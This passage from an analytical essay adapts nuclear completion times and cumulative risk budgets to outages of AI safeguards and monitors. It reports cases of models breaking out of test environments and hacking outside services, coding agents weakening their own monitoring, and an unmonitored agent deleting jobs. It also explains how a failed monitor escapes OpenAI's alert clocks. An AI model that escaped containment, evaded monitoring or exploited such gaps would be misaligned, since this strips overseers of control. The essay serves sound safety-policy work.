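This deals well with the twin plants, since owners who follow the same standard should get similar results for similar designs. It does less about omissions, because an accident left out of the standard will be missing from every model. Lyman (2009), also of the Union of Concerned Scientists, told the NRC that the group did not oppose using risk figures in principle, but wanted them to cover shutdown periods and harm to the public. The 2009 standard that the guide endorses covers reactors at power, and stops at core damage and large early releases. Lyman also wanted reviewers from outside the industry and validation against operating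 experience. According to the NRC, reactor owners' groups and other industry organisations developed and have carried out the peer review process.

Sensitivity studies are a further safeguard. The analyst sets an uncertain assumption to a pessimistic value and reruns the model to see whether the decision would change. At the example plant, two seven-day diesel outages use 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ of a yearly budget of 10⁻⁵, so they would still fit if the increment were two and a half times the estimate. Five would exceed the budget if the estimate were just over 5 percent too low. Sensitivity studies don't cover assumptions that nobody has thought to question.

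The NRC's strongest answer to Lochbaum's objection is that its policy since 1995 has been not to rely on risk estimates alone. Traditional requirements such as redundancy can protect against a design error that no model includes. The objection still applies where the NRC uses risk estimates to relax those requirements, because the protection they provide then depends on the estimates.

### Near misses as a check

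Near misses are more common than serious accidents, so they can partly test the estimates. The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor Program grew out of a 1978 review of an early reactor risk study and the Three Mile Island accident a year later. Analysts read the event reports that plants must file and calculate how close each event came to core damage. An event counts as a precursor if it added at least 10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage, and as a significant precursor if it added at least 10⁻³. The threshold for a precursor can be higher if the reactor tripped.

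The programme's list of significant precursors has more than 50 entries since 1969. Their probabilities add up to about 1.1, so if the estimates were right, these events should have led to about one core damage accident. The list excludes Three Mile Island, the only event in the programme's history that did damage a core. The close match between expected and actual accidents is reassuring but weak evidence that the estimates are right. Browns Ferry and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California, at 0.4 and 0.3, make up two-thirds of the total. If all the other estimates had been ten times too low, the expected number of accidents would have been about four, and the chance of seeing one or none would have been roughly 5 percent. This record is therefore evidence against a general tenfold underestimate, but it could not reveal a threefold one.

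The owners' models sometimes produced different results from the NRC's. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a later article with the same main title, reports that the industry's figure for the Browns Ferry fire was less than a hundredth of the NRC's. It attributes such gaps to immature models and scarce data, and adds that the models have since become more sophisticated.

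*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten precursors for 2024. Eight were faults in safety equipment that each lasted between 92 days and a year, far longer than the fixed completion times of hours or days. Six of the eight involved diesel generators. Short outages rarely add enough risk to qualify, so the list over-represents long ones. Still, a budget that counted only the hours after discovery would have missed most of the risk from these faults.

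The programme recorded 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, its lowest ten-year total. Two losses of grid power account for about 65 percent of their combined risk. Diesel failures have become more common, with 16 precursors in the last three years, equalling the record from 1990 to 1992, although the ten-year trend is not statistically significant. Hunter sees no sign that the spread of risk-based rules has raised cumulative risk.

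That finding mostly leaves out the routine outages that a cumulative budget would add up, because the NRC can rule out an event as a precursor if the equipment was out for less than its allowed time. The programme also does not examine security events, and plants do not usually have to report the failure of one part of a redundant system. The analysts score events with their own risk models, most of which omit internal fires and floods. Precursor data are therefore a good check on how often equipment fails and how long the failure stays hidden, but a much weaker check on the risk increment, because the score leaves out any accident missing from the model.

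## What AI developers do when a safeguard is missing

AI developers also have hidden outages of their safety measures, which they call safeguards. Safeguards include classifiers, which read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones, and monitors, which watch what an AI system does and alert staff to suspicious behaviour. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI described periods when some of their safeguards were missing, and both stopped part of their work while they made repairs.

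### A filter off for eleven months

Anthropic uses outside contractors to talk with its models and rate the answers. In May 2025 it first released models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the contractors' platforms until April 2026, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, The Next Web's account of the Risk Report that Anthropic published on 14 August 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

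The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and also the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to a reviewer, which could have revealed the problem. The remaining protection was the vendors' weak vetting of the contractors they hired. Anthropic thinks someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

Anthropic still had the raw transcripts. It used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything people had written on the platforms during those months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that could have had harmless or harmful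 uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

This review is like checking whether the grid failed while a backup diesel generator was out of service. If Sonnet 5 misses few dangerous conversations, the contractors took little or no advantage of the missing safeguard. One way to estimate how much it misses would be to measure the share of red-teaming exercises it flagged. But a good outcome may be partly luck, and a risk budget would count the risk from the outage whether or not any harm followed.

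Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the gap was open, did not treat the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, and the company has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low. The correction concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A commentary on the same document, thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that these ratings seem to have no strict definitions, so readers cannot tell from them how much risk the gap added.

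Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. The trust that can order a review had not ordered one for the August report.

Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that it had other gaps it did not know about. The August report describes two more cases. In April, an outsider told the company that a few contractors had obtained a credential that let them use its models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the credential gave them access to one of the most capable models without the biological classifiers. In the other case, an employee's AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) had access to sensitive resources, and nobody was monitoring it. Staff found out when the agent deleted other jobs, apparently by accident.

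Monitoring detected neither case. Anthropic contained the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks, so a faster response would have done little to reduce the total exposure time. For the main gap, sending a daily test request through every platform to check that the classifiers blocked it could have cut the hidden unavailability from eleven months to about a day.

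### OpenAI's two 30-minute clocks

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines that level and sets out when the company must add safety measures or slow down.

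OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company paused research jobs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way of executing code, then decided job by job what else could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

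Stopping a training run is easier than stopping a reactor. A pause delays work and costs money, but a paused run does not need cooling as a shut-down reactor does, and customers can keep using the models already released. A pause can also delay safety research, so OpenAI gave that research priority when it moved jobs to more secure systems.

OpenAI previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. Its new rules require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools. For Astra, they also require monitoring whenever the trained model uses tools to carry out tasks.

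OpenAI set two time targets. When the monitoring system detects concerning activity, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to confirm that the alert is a false alarm, and if they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. A dangerous activity could therefore continue for up to an hour after detection even if the company meets both targets.

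Both clocks start when the monitor detects something, so neither starts if the monitor stops working. An agent could then work unwatched for a week without anyone missing either target, although this would break the rule that requires monitoring. A nuclear completion time starts when the equipment becomes inoperable, whether or not anything dangerous happens. A developer could get a similar effect by having each monitor send a regular signal and treating a missing signal as an alarm.

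OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used for the inference it covers, though the figure varies. When processors are scarce, managers have a reason to let some work run unmonitored, much as the price of electricity gives owners a reason to keep a reactor running.

### Running without safeguards on purpose

Developers sometimes turn off safeguards deliberately. For example, testers measuring how well a model can hack need a version whose classifiers don't block the attempt. This is like taking a working diesel generator apart for servicing, because the operator chooses the time and can arrange other protection first.

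On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during evaluations. The models were running without their cybersecurity safeguards for these evaluations, and a misconfigured test environment at an outside company gave them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only checked a sample of transcripts afterwards.

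Anthropic then paused several kinds of work. By 31 August it had restarted most of it.

| Work paused | What Anthropic added | Status on 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own hacking evaluations | A classifier that blocks attempts to escape, and stronger isolation for high-risk tests | Running again after a brief pause |
| Outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models | A set of required practices for the testers | Running again |
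| Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | A similar classifier | Mostly running again after several weeks, with some tasks awaiting manual review or an updated classifier |

The new classifier for evaluations blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much safer than waiting up to an hour for staff to decide, if the classifier is running and recognises the action as suspicious. Participants at a US government workshop on AI incidents warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

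The practices for outside testers compensate for the missing safeguards. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. A monitor should follow the model's actions throughout and end the run if the model goes beyond the permitted scope. Anthropic is also building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

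In April, Anthropic stopped changing its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. During the pause, it found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks in use, and reinstated those only after repairing and recertifying them.

Some faulty tasks still got through because reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. OpenAI's rule for top-priority alerts depends on a similar judgement. If a team wrongly decides within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the activity continues.

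### A safety case for each kind of work

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened its monitoring during routine engineering work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. It said neither case had received the top-priority rating that immediately pages the security team. OpenAI intends that each type of workload will need its own safety case for monitoring, and that any workload that falls short will stop automatically. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

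A good case would need to show that the monitor covers all the work in the category and catches the behaviour it is meant to. It would also need to explain how staff would learn that the monitor had stopped, since the two 30-minute clocks do not cover this. If automatic termination also applies when a monitor fails partway through a job, the job in effect has a completion time of zero. This would be stricter than the American nuclear rules for most equipment, but reasonable for work that a developer can stop safely.

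Much depends on what counts as falling short. A safety case may describe a category of work accurately but miss a job that somebody has set up differently. Anthropic's February assessment had this kind of weakness, because it covered the models but overlooked one of the routes through which people used them. Automatic termination also needs an up-to-date list of everything running, and a check that does not depend on the monitor, because one fault could otherwise disable both the monitor and the mechanism that should stop the work.

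### The US government's practices

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Their document calls AI "super intelligence", following a presidential order.

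Operators should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, control failures, and monitor outages or tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Losing a monitor is therefore reason enough to act under these practices, but not under OpenAI's two clocks. Before restarting agents, operators should check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. They should start or resume training, evaluations or deployments only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

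Operators should also record their decisions and the remaining risks when they return to normal work, as the Russian technology site iXBT notes in *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026). If they recorded those risks as numbers, they could add them up over a year.

The agencies ask developers to report near misses as well as incidents. These reports could eventually provide the kind of evidence the NRC gets from its precursor programme, although reporting is mandatory for nuclear plants and voluntary for AI developers. The Next Web observes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own safeguards, but outsiders can infer little from this about whether other companies have had similar gaps.

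The definitions also leave out some outages. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls. A near miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Anthropic's classifier gap would probably not count as either, because the danger came from people who might misuse a model. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering further guidance on misuse and malfunctions. That guidance might cover cases like this.

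### No published limit on time

As of early December 2026, no AI developer or regulator appears to have published a numerical limit on how long a system may run without one of its safety measures. The published times for AI systems are all for responding to an alert.

| Rule | What triggers it | Time allowed | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical US nuclear completion time | Equipment becomes inoperable | Often 72 hours or seven days | Restore it or shut down |
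| OpenAI's alert target | The monitoring system finds concerning activity | 30 minutes | Issue an alert |
| OpenAI's rule for top-priority alerts | The monitoring system pages staff | 30 minutes | Pause unless it is a false alarm |
| OpenAI's planned safety cases | A workload falls short | No figure given | Terminate it automatically |
| US government practices | Causes including monitor outages and tampering | Left to the operator | Follow the operator's shutdown policy |

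A developer whose rules require monitoring at all times may not need a separate limit on time without it, provided something enforces the requirement immediately. If enforcement depends on somebody noticing a lapse, the lapse can continue until they do, which took eleven months for Anthropic's classifiers. A strict rule also gives staff little guidance during a short fault in a service that cannot easily stop, so they have to decide what to do under pressure.

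### Conditions for restarting

Developers have published more about when they will stop than about when they may resume. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a level of hacking ability at which the company must act. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards. Critics call such a condition circular, because the company may continue once its safeguards are adequate but has not published a measurable definition of "adequate".

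Anthropic's account has a similar gap, because it does not list the criteria its teams had to meet before returning to normal work. In the spring the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict criteria for each team's return to its usual projects. Most teams had met them by early summer. The US government practices leave the final decision to senior leaders. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, a repaired diesel generator counts as operable only when it meets the requirements in the plant's licence, which inspectors can read.

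Developers have reasons to avoid a fixed standard. Some of these failures are new to them, so a number chosen in a hurry may be wrong, and one standard may not suit every kind of work. OpenAI's decision to review each job separately may have been stricter than a general rule. But outsiders cannot tell whether it was, and the people who decide have a financial interest in restarting.

Published triggers can change too. In February, Anthropic softened an earlier commitment to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It has also reworded two of its risk thresholds. The one for novel weapons used to cover AI that could significantly help an attacker, but now requires AI that can replace scarce human expertise. thezvi thinks developers will probably modify or get around a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A condition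 for resuming would face the same pressure, but if it were public, outsiders could at least see when a company changed it.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that several weeks earlier it had restored limited internal access to a model that had got around the limits of its isolated environment. Before restoring access, the company replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the harmful actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. A developer could make this kind of test a measurable condition for restarting by stating in advance how many cases it will replay and how many misses it will accept.

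A monitor that catches all of 20 test cases could still miss as many as one harmful action in seven, at the usual 95 percent confidence. To show with the same confidence that it misses no more than one in 100, the developer would need about 300 cases without a miss. The cases would also have to resemble what the model will do next, and a more capable model may misbehave in ways that no earlier case contains. The developer would therefore have to repeat the test for each new model, adding new cases to the old ones.

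## Setting a risk budget for an AI system

A developer could decide in advance, as nuclear plants do, how much risk it will accept from running with a safeguard missing. This section illustrates such a budget for an imaginary company, using invented rates and limits. The company hosts a model that customers use for conversation and for running agents. Its two safety measures are a filter that blocks dangerous requests and answers, and a monitor that can stop the agents.

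### The harm and the exposure

The company needs to define a serious event before anyone can estimate how often one happens. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) quotes xAI's threshold for misuse, which is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a disaster that killed 500 people might not count. The imaginary company adopts xAI's figures and also applies them to harm by agents.

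Requests are a suitable unit of exposure for the filter, but agent-hours work better for the monitor because one request can set an agent working for a whole day. Suppose the service handles a billion requests and five million agent-hours a year. The company converts both into the added probability of a serious event so that it can track them as a single total.

### The degraded states

AI safety measures often keep running while they become less effective. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a proposal for firms that depend on AI, warns that a limit on time out of service misses this kind of failure. It recommends regularly checking a model against test cases with known answers and deciding in advance when a degrading model counts as failed. The company therefore sends the filter a set of dangerous test requests every day. The filter normally stops 99 percent of them. The company treats it as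 weakened below 98 percent and as out of service below 90 percent.

The filter's rates come from the earlier service with an allowance of 88 hours a year.

| State of the whole service | Risk rate per year | Risk increment per year | Time to use a budget of 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything working | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | No limit |
| Filter weakened | 1 × 10⁻³ | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 40 days |
| Monitor out | 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻³ | 18 days |
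| Filter out | 1 × 10⁻² | 9.9 × 10⁻³ | 88 hours |
| Filter and monitor out | 5 × 10⁻² | 5 × 10⁻² | 18 hours |

Losing both measures at once adds more risk than the two separate outages combined, because each catches some of what the other misses. For a partial outage, the company deducts risk from the budget for each affected request or agent-hour. An unfiltered request adds about 10⁻¹¹ of risk and an unmonitored agent-hour adds 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the whole budget would allow about ten million unfiltered requests or 250,000 unmonitored agent-hours.

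### The limits and who enforces them

The company sets its cumulative risk budget at 10⁻⁴ in any 365 days. No single outage may use more than a quarter of that, which is about 22 hours with the filter out. The risk at any moment may not exceed a rate of 2 × 10⁻² a year, so the service can run without the filter while the monitor works, but not when both are out.

When an outage affects only part of the service, the company has to compare the ceiling with the risk rate that would result if the whole service were in that state. If 1 percent of the service lost both measures, the average risk rate across the service would be 6 × 10⁻⁴ a year, far below the ceiling, even though the customers in that 1 percent would have no protection. When an outage reaches any of the limits, the company blocks the affected requests and pauses the affected agents.

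A company that sets its own risk budget has an incentive to set a large one. Levy and Perl argue that engineering cannot determine what failure rate is acceptable, and that a public authority should set the rate openly before anyone tests the system. No authority has done so for a service like this one, so the company publishes its budget and the reasons for it.

Someone also has to act when the account runs low. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends giving each monitored condition a threshold, a response, a deadline and a responsible authority. In the imaginary company, a safety office outside the product teams keeps the account. The engineer on duty can block requests or pause agents without asking anyone, but only a named executive can approve an exception. Few developers had published rules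 this specific by the end of 2025. Stelling and colleagues found that, of 12 developers, only Anthropic described a role like an executive risk officer in detail, and that it was often unclear who would make the final decision about a pause.

### Similar proposals

The closest published design is in *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026), which proposes keeping a running total of the unrecoverable losses that a group of AI agents could cause. Before an agent acts, software outside its control makes a deliberately high estimate of the loss likely to remain after any refund or repair. The software refuses the action if adding this estimate would push the total over its limit.

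Mohammadi tested the idea in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents that react to the same price rise. With a limit on each purchase but no shared account, the agents exceeded the group's $250,000 limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4 times the limit on average. With the shared account they never exceeded it, but only 14 percent of the sudden burst of purchases went through. The shared account fails to protect the group if the charges are too low or leave out a shared cause that makes many agents lose money together.

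That account deducts for actions even when every control works, whereas an outage budget deducts for running without a control. Both could use the same rule for exceptions. In Mohammadi's design, an approved exception gets its own allocation and record, so nobody can mistake it for unused budget. The imaginary company handles exceptions the same way.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) also prices each action before an agent takes it and deducts that price from the remaining reserve. The component budgets in *CENTRY* limit current risk and do not add up outages over time.

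A limit on steps could help with agents that are already running when the monitor fails. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) derives one from two numbers. At each step, the agent has a chance e of escaping control, and the run has a chance h of ending for any reason, including the monitor stopping it. The chance of losing control within K steps is then:

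(e / h) × (1 − (1 − h)ᴷ)

Suppose e is one in a million and the company accepts a one in 10,000 chance of losing control in a run. If the monitor is working and h is one in 100, the agent stays within that limit however many steps it takes. If losing the monitor cuts h to one in 1,000, the agent must stop after 105 steps. The formula assumes that both chances stay constant, so it would be wrong for an agent whose behavior depends on how many steps it has left.

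### Charging an eleven-month gap

The illustrative rates give a sense of how much a gap like Anthropic's, in which filters did not cover contractors' platforms for eleven months, could use. This is not an estimate of the real risk, since neither the rates nor the shares of exposure come from Anthropic. If the platforms carried 1 percent of the service's exposure, the charge would be:

0.01 × 11/12 × 9.9 × 10⁻³ = 9.1 × 10⁻⁵

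That is 91 percent of a year's budget. If they carried 10 percent, the gap would use about nine years' worth.

Both figures are based on the assumption that a contractor's request is as dangerous as anyone else's, so they would be too low if people seeking weapons took the job to get unfiltered access. If a daily test had revealed the gap within a day, the 1 percent case would have used only about 0.3 percent of the budget.

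Once the filter covered the platforms again, the company could keep running the service, but in the 10 percent case it would have no allowance for further outages for almost eleven months. During that time, it would have to block requests immediately if the filter developed a new fault. Recovery would be slower still under the refilling allowance described earlier. In the 10 percent case, the gap equals about 800 hours with the filter out across the whole service, and the allowance refills by only 66 hours a year. Making up the gap would take more than ten years, which is probably too long to be useful. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a stricter response when a model has run beyond what its safeguards could handle and has caused losses. The operator would have to halt the model, audit everything it did in that period and repair the harm. The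 operator could restart the model only after checking the safeguards against the abilities it had shown.

### Where the risk increments come from

The filter's risk increment combines three estimates from the earlier examples: 10,000 dangerous requests a day, a working filter that stops 99 percent of them, and a one in 365 million chance of a serious event from each request that gets through. Each estimate needs a different kind of evidence.

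Records of incidents and blocked requests can show how often people try something dangerous, but the figure is usually too low because unnoticed attempts are not counted. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) examined 36 publicly documented failures and found that 19 had set off no alert and were discovered through audits, manual reviews or complaints. Records also cannot establish the rate of very rare events. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate of serious events without the filter is below 10⁻² a year, the company would have to run the service unfiltered for 300 years without one.

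Red-team tests can show how much a safety measure contributes. Testers send the same dangerous requests with a filter working, weakened and switched off, and compare how many useful answers they get. This gives good evidence of the ratio of useful answers between two states, but doesn't show how many real users would try or what they would do with an answer. The results also depend on how the tests are worded. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in formatting made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time.

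Estimates of the chance that an answer leads to a serious event depend mostly on expert judgement. Experts can break the path to an attack into steps, such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection, and estimate each one. But they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and agreement among them may not help much if they all rely on the same few studies. The company should therefore budget with a figure near the high end of their range and record it as provisional. *CENTRY* has a similar rule for its records, in which a suspected cause of risk stays provisional until later evidence, such as an audit, supports it.

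### Certifying a failure rate

Statistical testing can provide stronger evidence for some systems. Levy and Perl propose a budget for an AI system that faces harder conditions at some times than at others:

Σ ωᵢ × P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ

Here εᵢ is a condition, ωᵢ is how often the system meets it, P is the chance of failure in that condition, and δ is the overall limit. Their example is a car's emergency braking system, with the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. These figures for its camera are invented:

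| Condition | Share of operating hours | Chance of failure per hour | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 5% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Total | | | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The camera just meets the limit. An outage budget works the same way, weighting each degraded state by its share of exposure, but it counts only the increase in risk over normal operation.

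To estimate the chance of failure, the developer adds small random disturbances to sample images and records the network's confidence in its most likely wrong answer. The developer then fits a normal distribution to these scores and calculates how often a score would cross the failure threshold. Averaging over many images and adding a margin for sampling error gives an upper limit on the failure rate.

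The guarantee holds only if the scores follow a normal distribution, the sample represents real use, conditions stay within the range tested and failures are random rather than malicious. A filter for dangerous requests violates the last condition, because some users search for wording it misses. Language models' scores also often fail the test for a normal distribution when testers add typing errors. In one such check, the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exact figures, but the guarantee no longer applied.

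Very low limits are also impractical to certify this way. The method uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the margin for sampling error. At 99 percent confidence, certifying a limit of one in 1,000 takes about 2.3 million sample images, and certifying a limit of 10⁻⁹ takes more than 10¹⁸, even if none of them reveals a failure. Levy and Perl present the braking system as a worked example and have not certified a real one. The imaginary company could use the method to help measure how well the filter handles ordinary variation in requests, but not to measure the risk from deliberate misuse.

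### If nobody knows the probabilities

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that probabilistic risk assessment is impractical for systems built on large language models because analysts cannot list everything that might go wrong and attackers adapt to the defences. They recommend drawing on more than 100 probability-free strategies from other fields, such as using several different filters, moving to a safe state when something unusual happens, and working through checklists of possible failures.

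A company that accepts this argument can still limit its outages by ranking them. Bajaj does something similar for failures in general, sorting uses of AI into four classes that allow between 1 and 100 failures per 1,000 requests, with severe failures counting for more. For outages, the classes could have fixed time limits:

| Class of outage | Longest single outage | Most in any 365 days |
|---|---|---|
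| Filter and monitor out | None | None |
| Filter out | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Monitor out | 24 hours | 5 days |
| Filter weakened | 7 days | 14 days |

An engineer can apply these limits without a risk model. The yearly column prevents the repeated short outages that nuclear completion times allow, and the top row covers the most dangerous overlap.

The limits still imply a judgement about probability, since allowing five times as long without the monitor as without the filter treats the filter as about five times as important. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that developers should put a number on their uncertainty, even if it is a guess, because others can then criticise it. With the illustrative rates, using every allowance in the table would add about 9 × 10⁻⁵ to the risk, just within the budget. If an expert thought the filter's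 increment was ten times too low, the company could see that the filter's 24-hour allowance alone would use almost three years' budget.

Fixed classes are probably the better starting point, with the estimated charges recorded beside them. Gutfraind and Bier also expect risk management to move towards estimated frequencies as data accumulate.

### If the system keeps changing

A risk increment the company measured for one model may be wrong for the next. A more capable model could make each unfiltered answer more dangerous, and new tools could let an unmonitored agent do more damage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises safety cases for advanced AI on similar grounds. In older safety-critical industries, engineers develop a safety case alongside the system and maintain it until the system goes out of use, whereas safety cases for advanced AI mostly argue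 that a finished model is safe to deploy.

The imaginary company's estimates expire after 90 days, or sooner if it releases a new model, gives agents new tools or changes a safety measure. Until it repeats its tests, it counts outages against the risk budget at ten times the old rate. That cuts the filter's allowed downtime to about nine hours a year, which gives the product teams a reason to finish the tests before the release.

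This works best when changes are distinct. Some systems change a little every day, and the company would be tempted to call each change too small to matter, though the 90-day limit eventually catches gradual changes. The tenfold charge is arbitrary, and a large jump in ability could increase the risk more than tenfold. For a model much more capable than the last, it would be safer to allow no outages until the tests are complete.

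### If the harm is irreversible

Some people would reject any risk budget above zero for an irreversible catastrophe. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) takes this position on a few uses, such as giving an AI system direct control of nuclear weapons, which it would rule out regardless of the benefits and safeguards.

A budget can include a zero allowance for particular states. The company could build its service so that a question about dangerous biology gets no answer unless the filter has approved it. If the filter stops, those answers stop too, while the rest of the service continues. This design is much stronger than an instruction to shut down quickly, because it does not depend on anyone noticing the fault. The design does not help if the filter is running but approves everything, so the daily tests are still needed.

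A zero allowance removes only the added risk from known outages. The service still has a risk rate of 10⁻⁴ a year with everything working. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of regulators requiring developers to keep the risk of a major disaster from AI-enabled biological weapons below one in 100,000. If that were a yearly limit and all of the service's risk came from such weapons, its risk would be ten times the limit before any outage. Someone who considers the baseline risk unacceptable should therefore oppose running the service at all, however strict its outage budget.

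### Room in company frameworks and the law

Frontier safety frameworks, in which AI developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, are an obvious place for such a limit. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria from established risk management, and the totals ranged from 8 to 34 percent. None expressed the company's risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, or set a measurable standard for the safeguards on a released model, such as a maximum rate at which users get around them. Most of the companies would therefore have needed to define their tolerance before deciding how much of it to allow for outages.

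As of January 2026, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers define their own criteria for acceptable risk (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). A cumulative budget could be one of those criteria. Developers must also reassess a model if they have reason to believe that something has "materially undermined" their earlier argument for its safety, but they decide for themselves when that has happened. A company could commit in advance to treating an exhausted budget as such a case, so that a figure would trigger the reassessment instead of a vague judgement.

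California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to send regulators confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Those summaries could report the outage total for the past year, the longest outage and how long it went unnoticed. They would cover a developer's own agents but not services for outside customers. For those services, both laws rely mainly on a report before release, which cannot show whether a safeguard fails later.

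SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. A published budget would make violations easier to prove, so a company worried about fines has a reason to keep its promises vague. Regulators could remove the advantage of vagueness by requiring every large developer to publish a limit. To enforce these limits, they would also need the outage records and test results, because the quarterly summaries do not have to include the underlying data.
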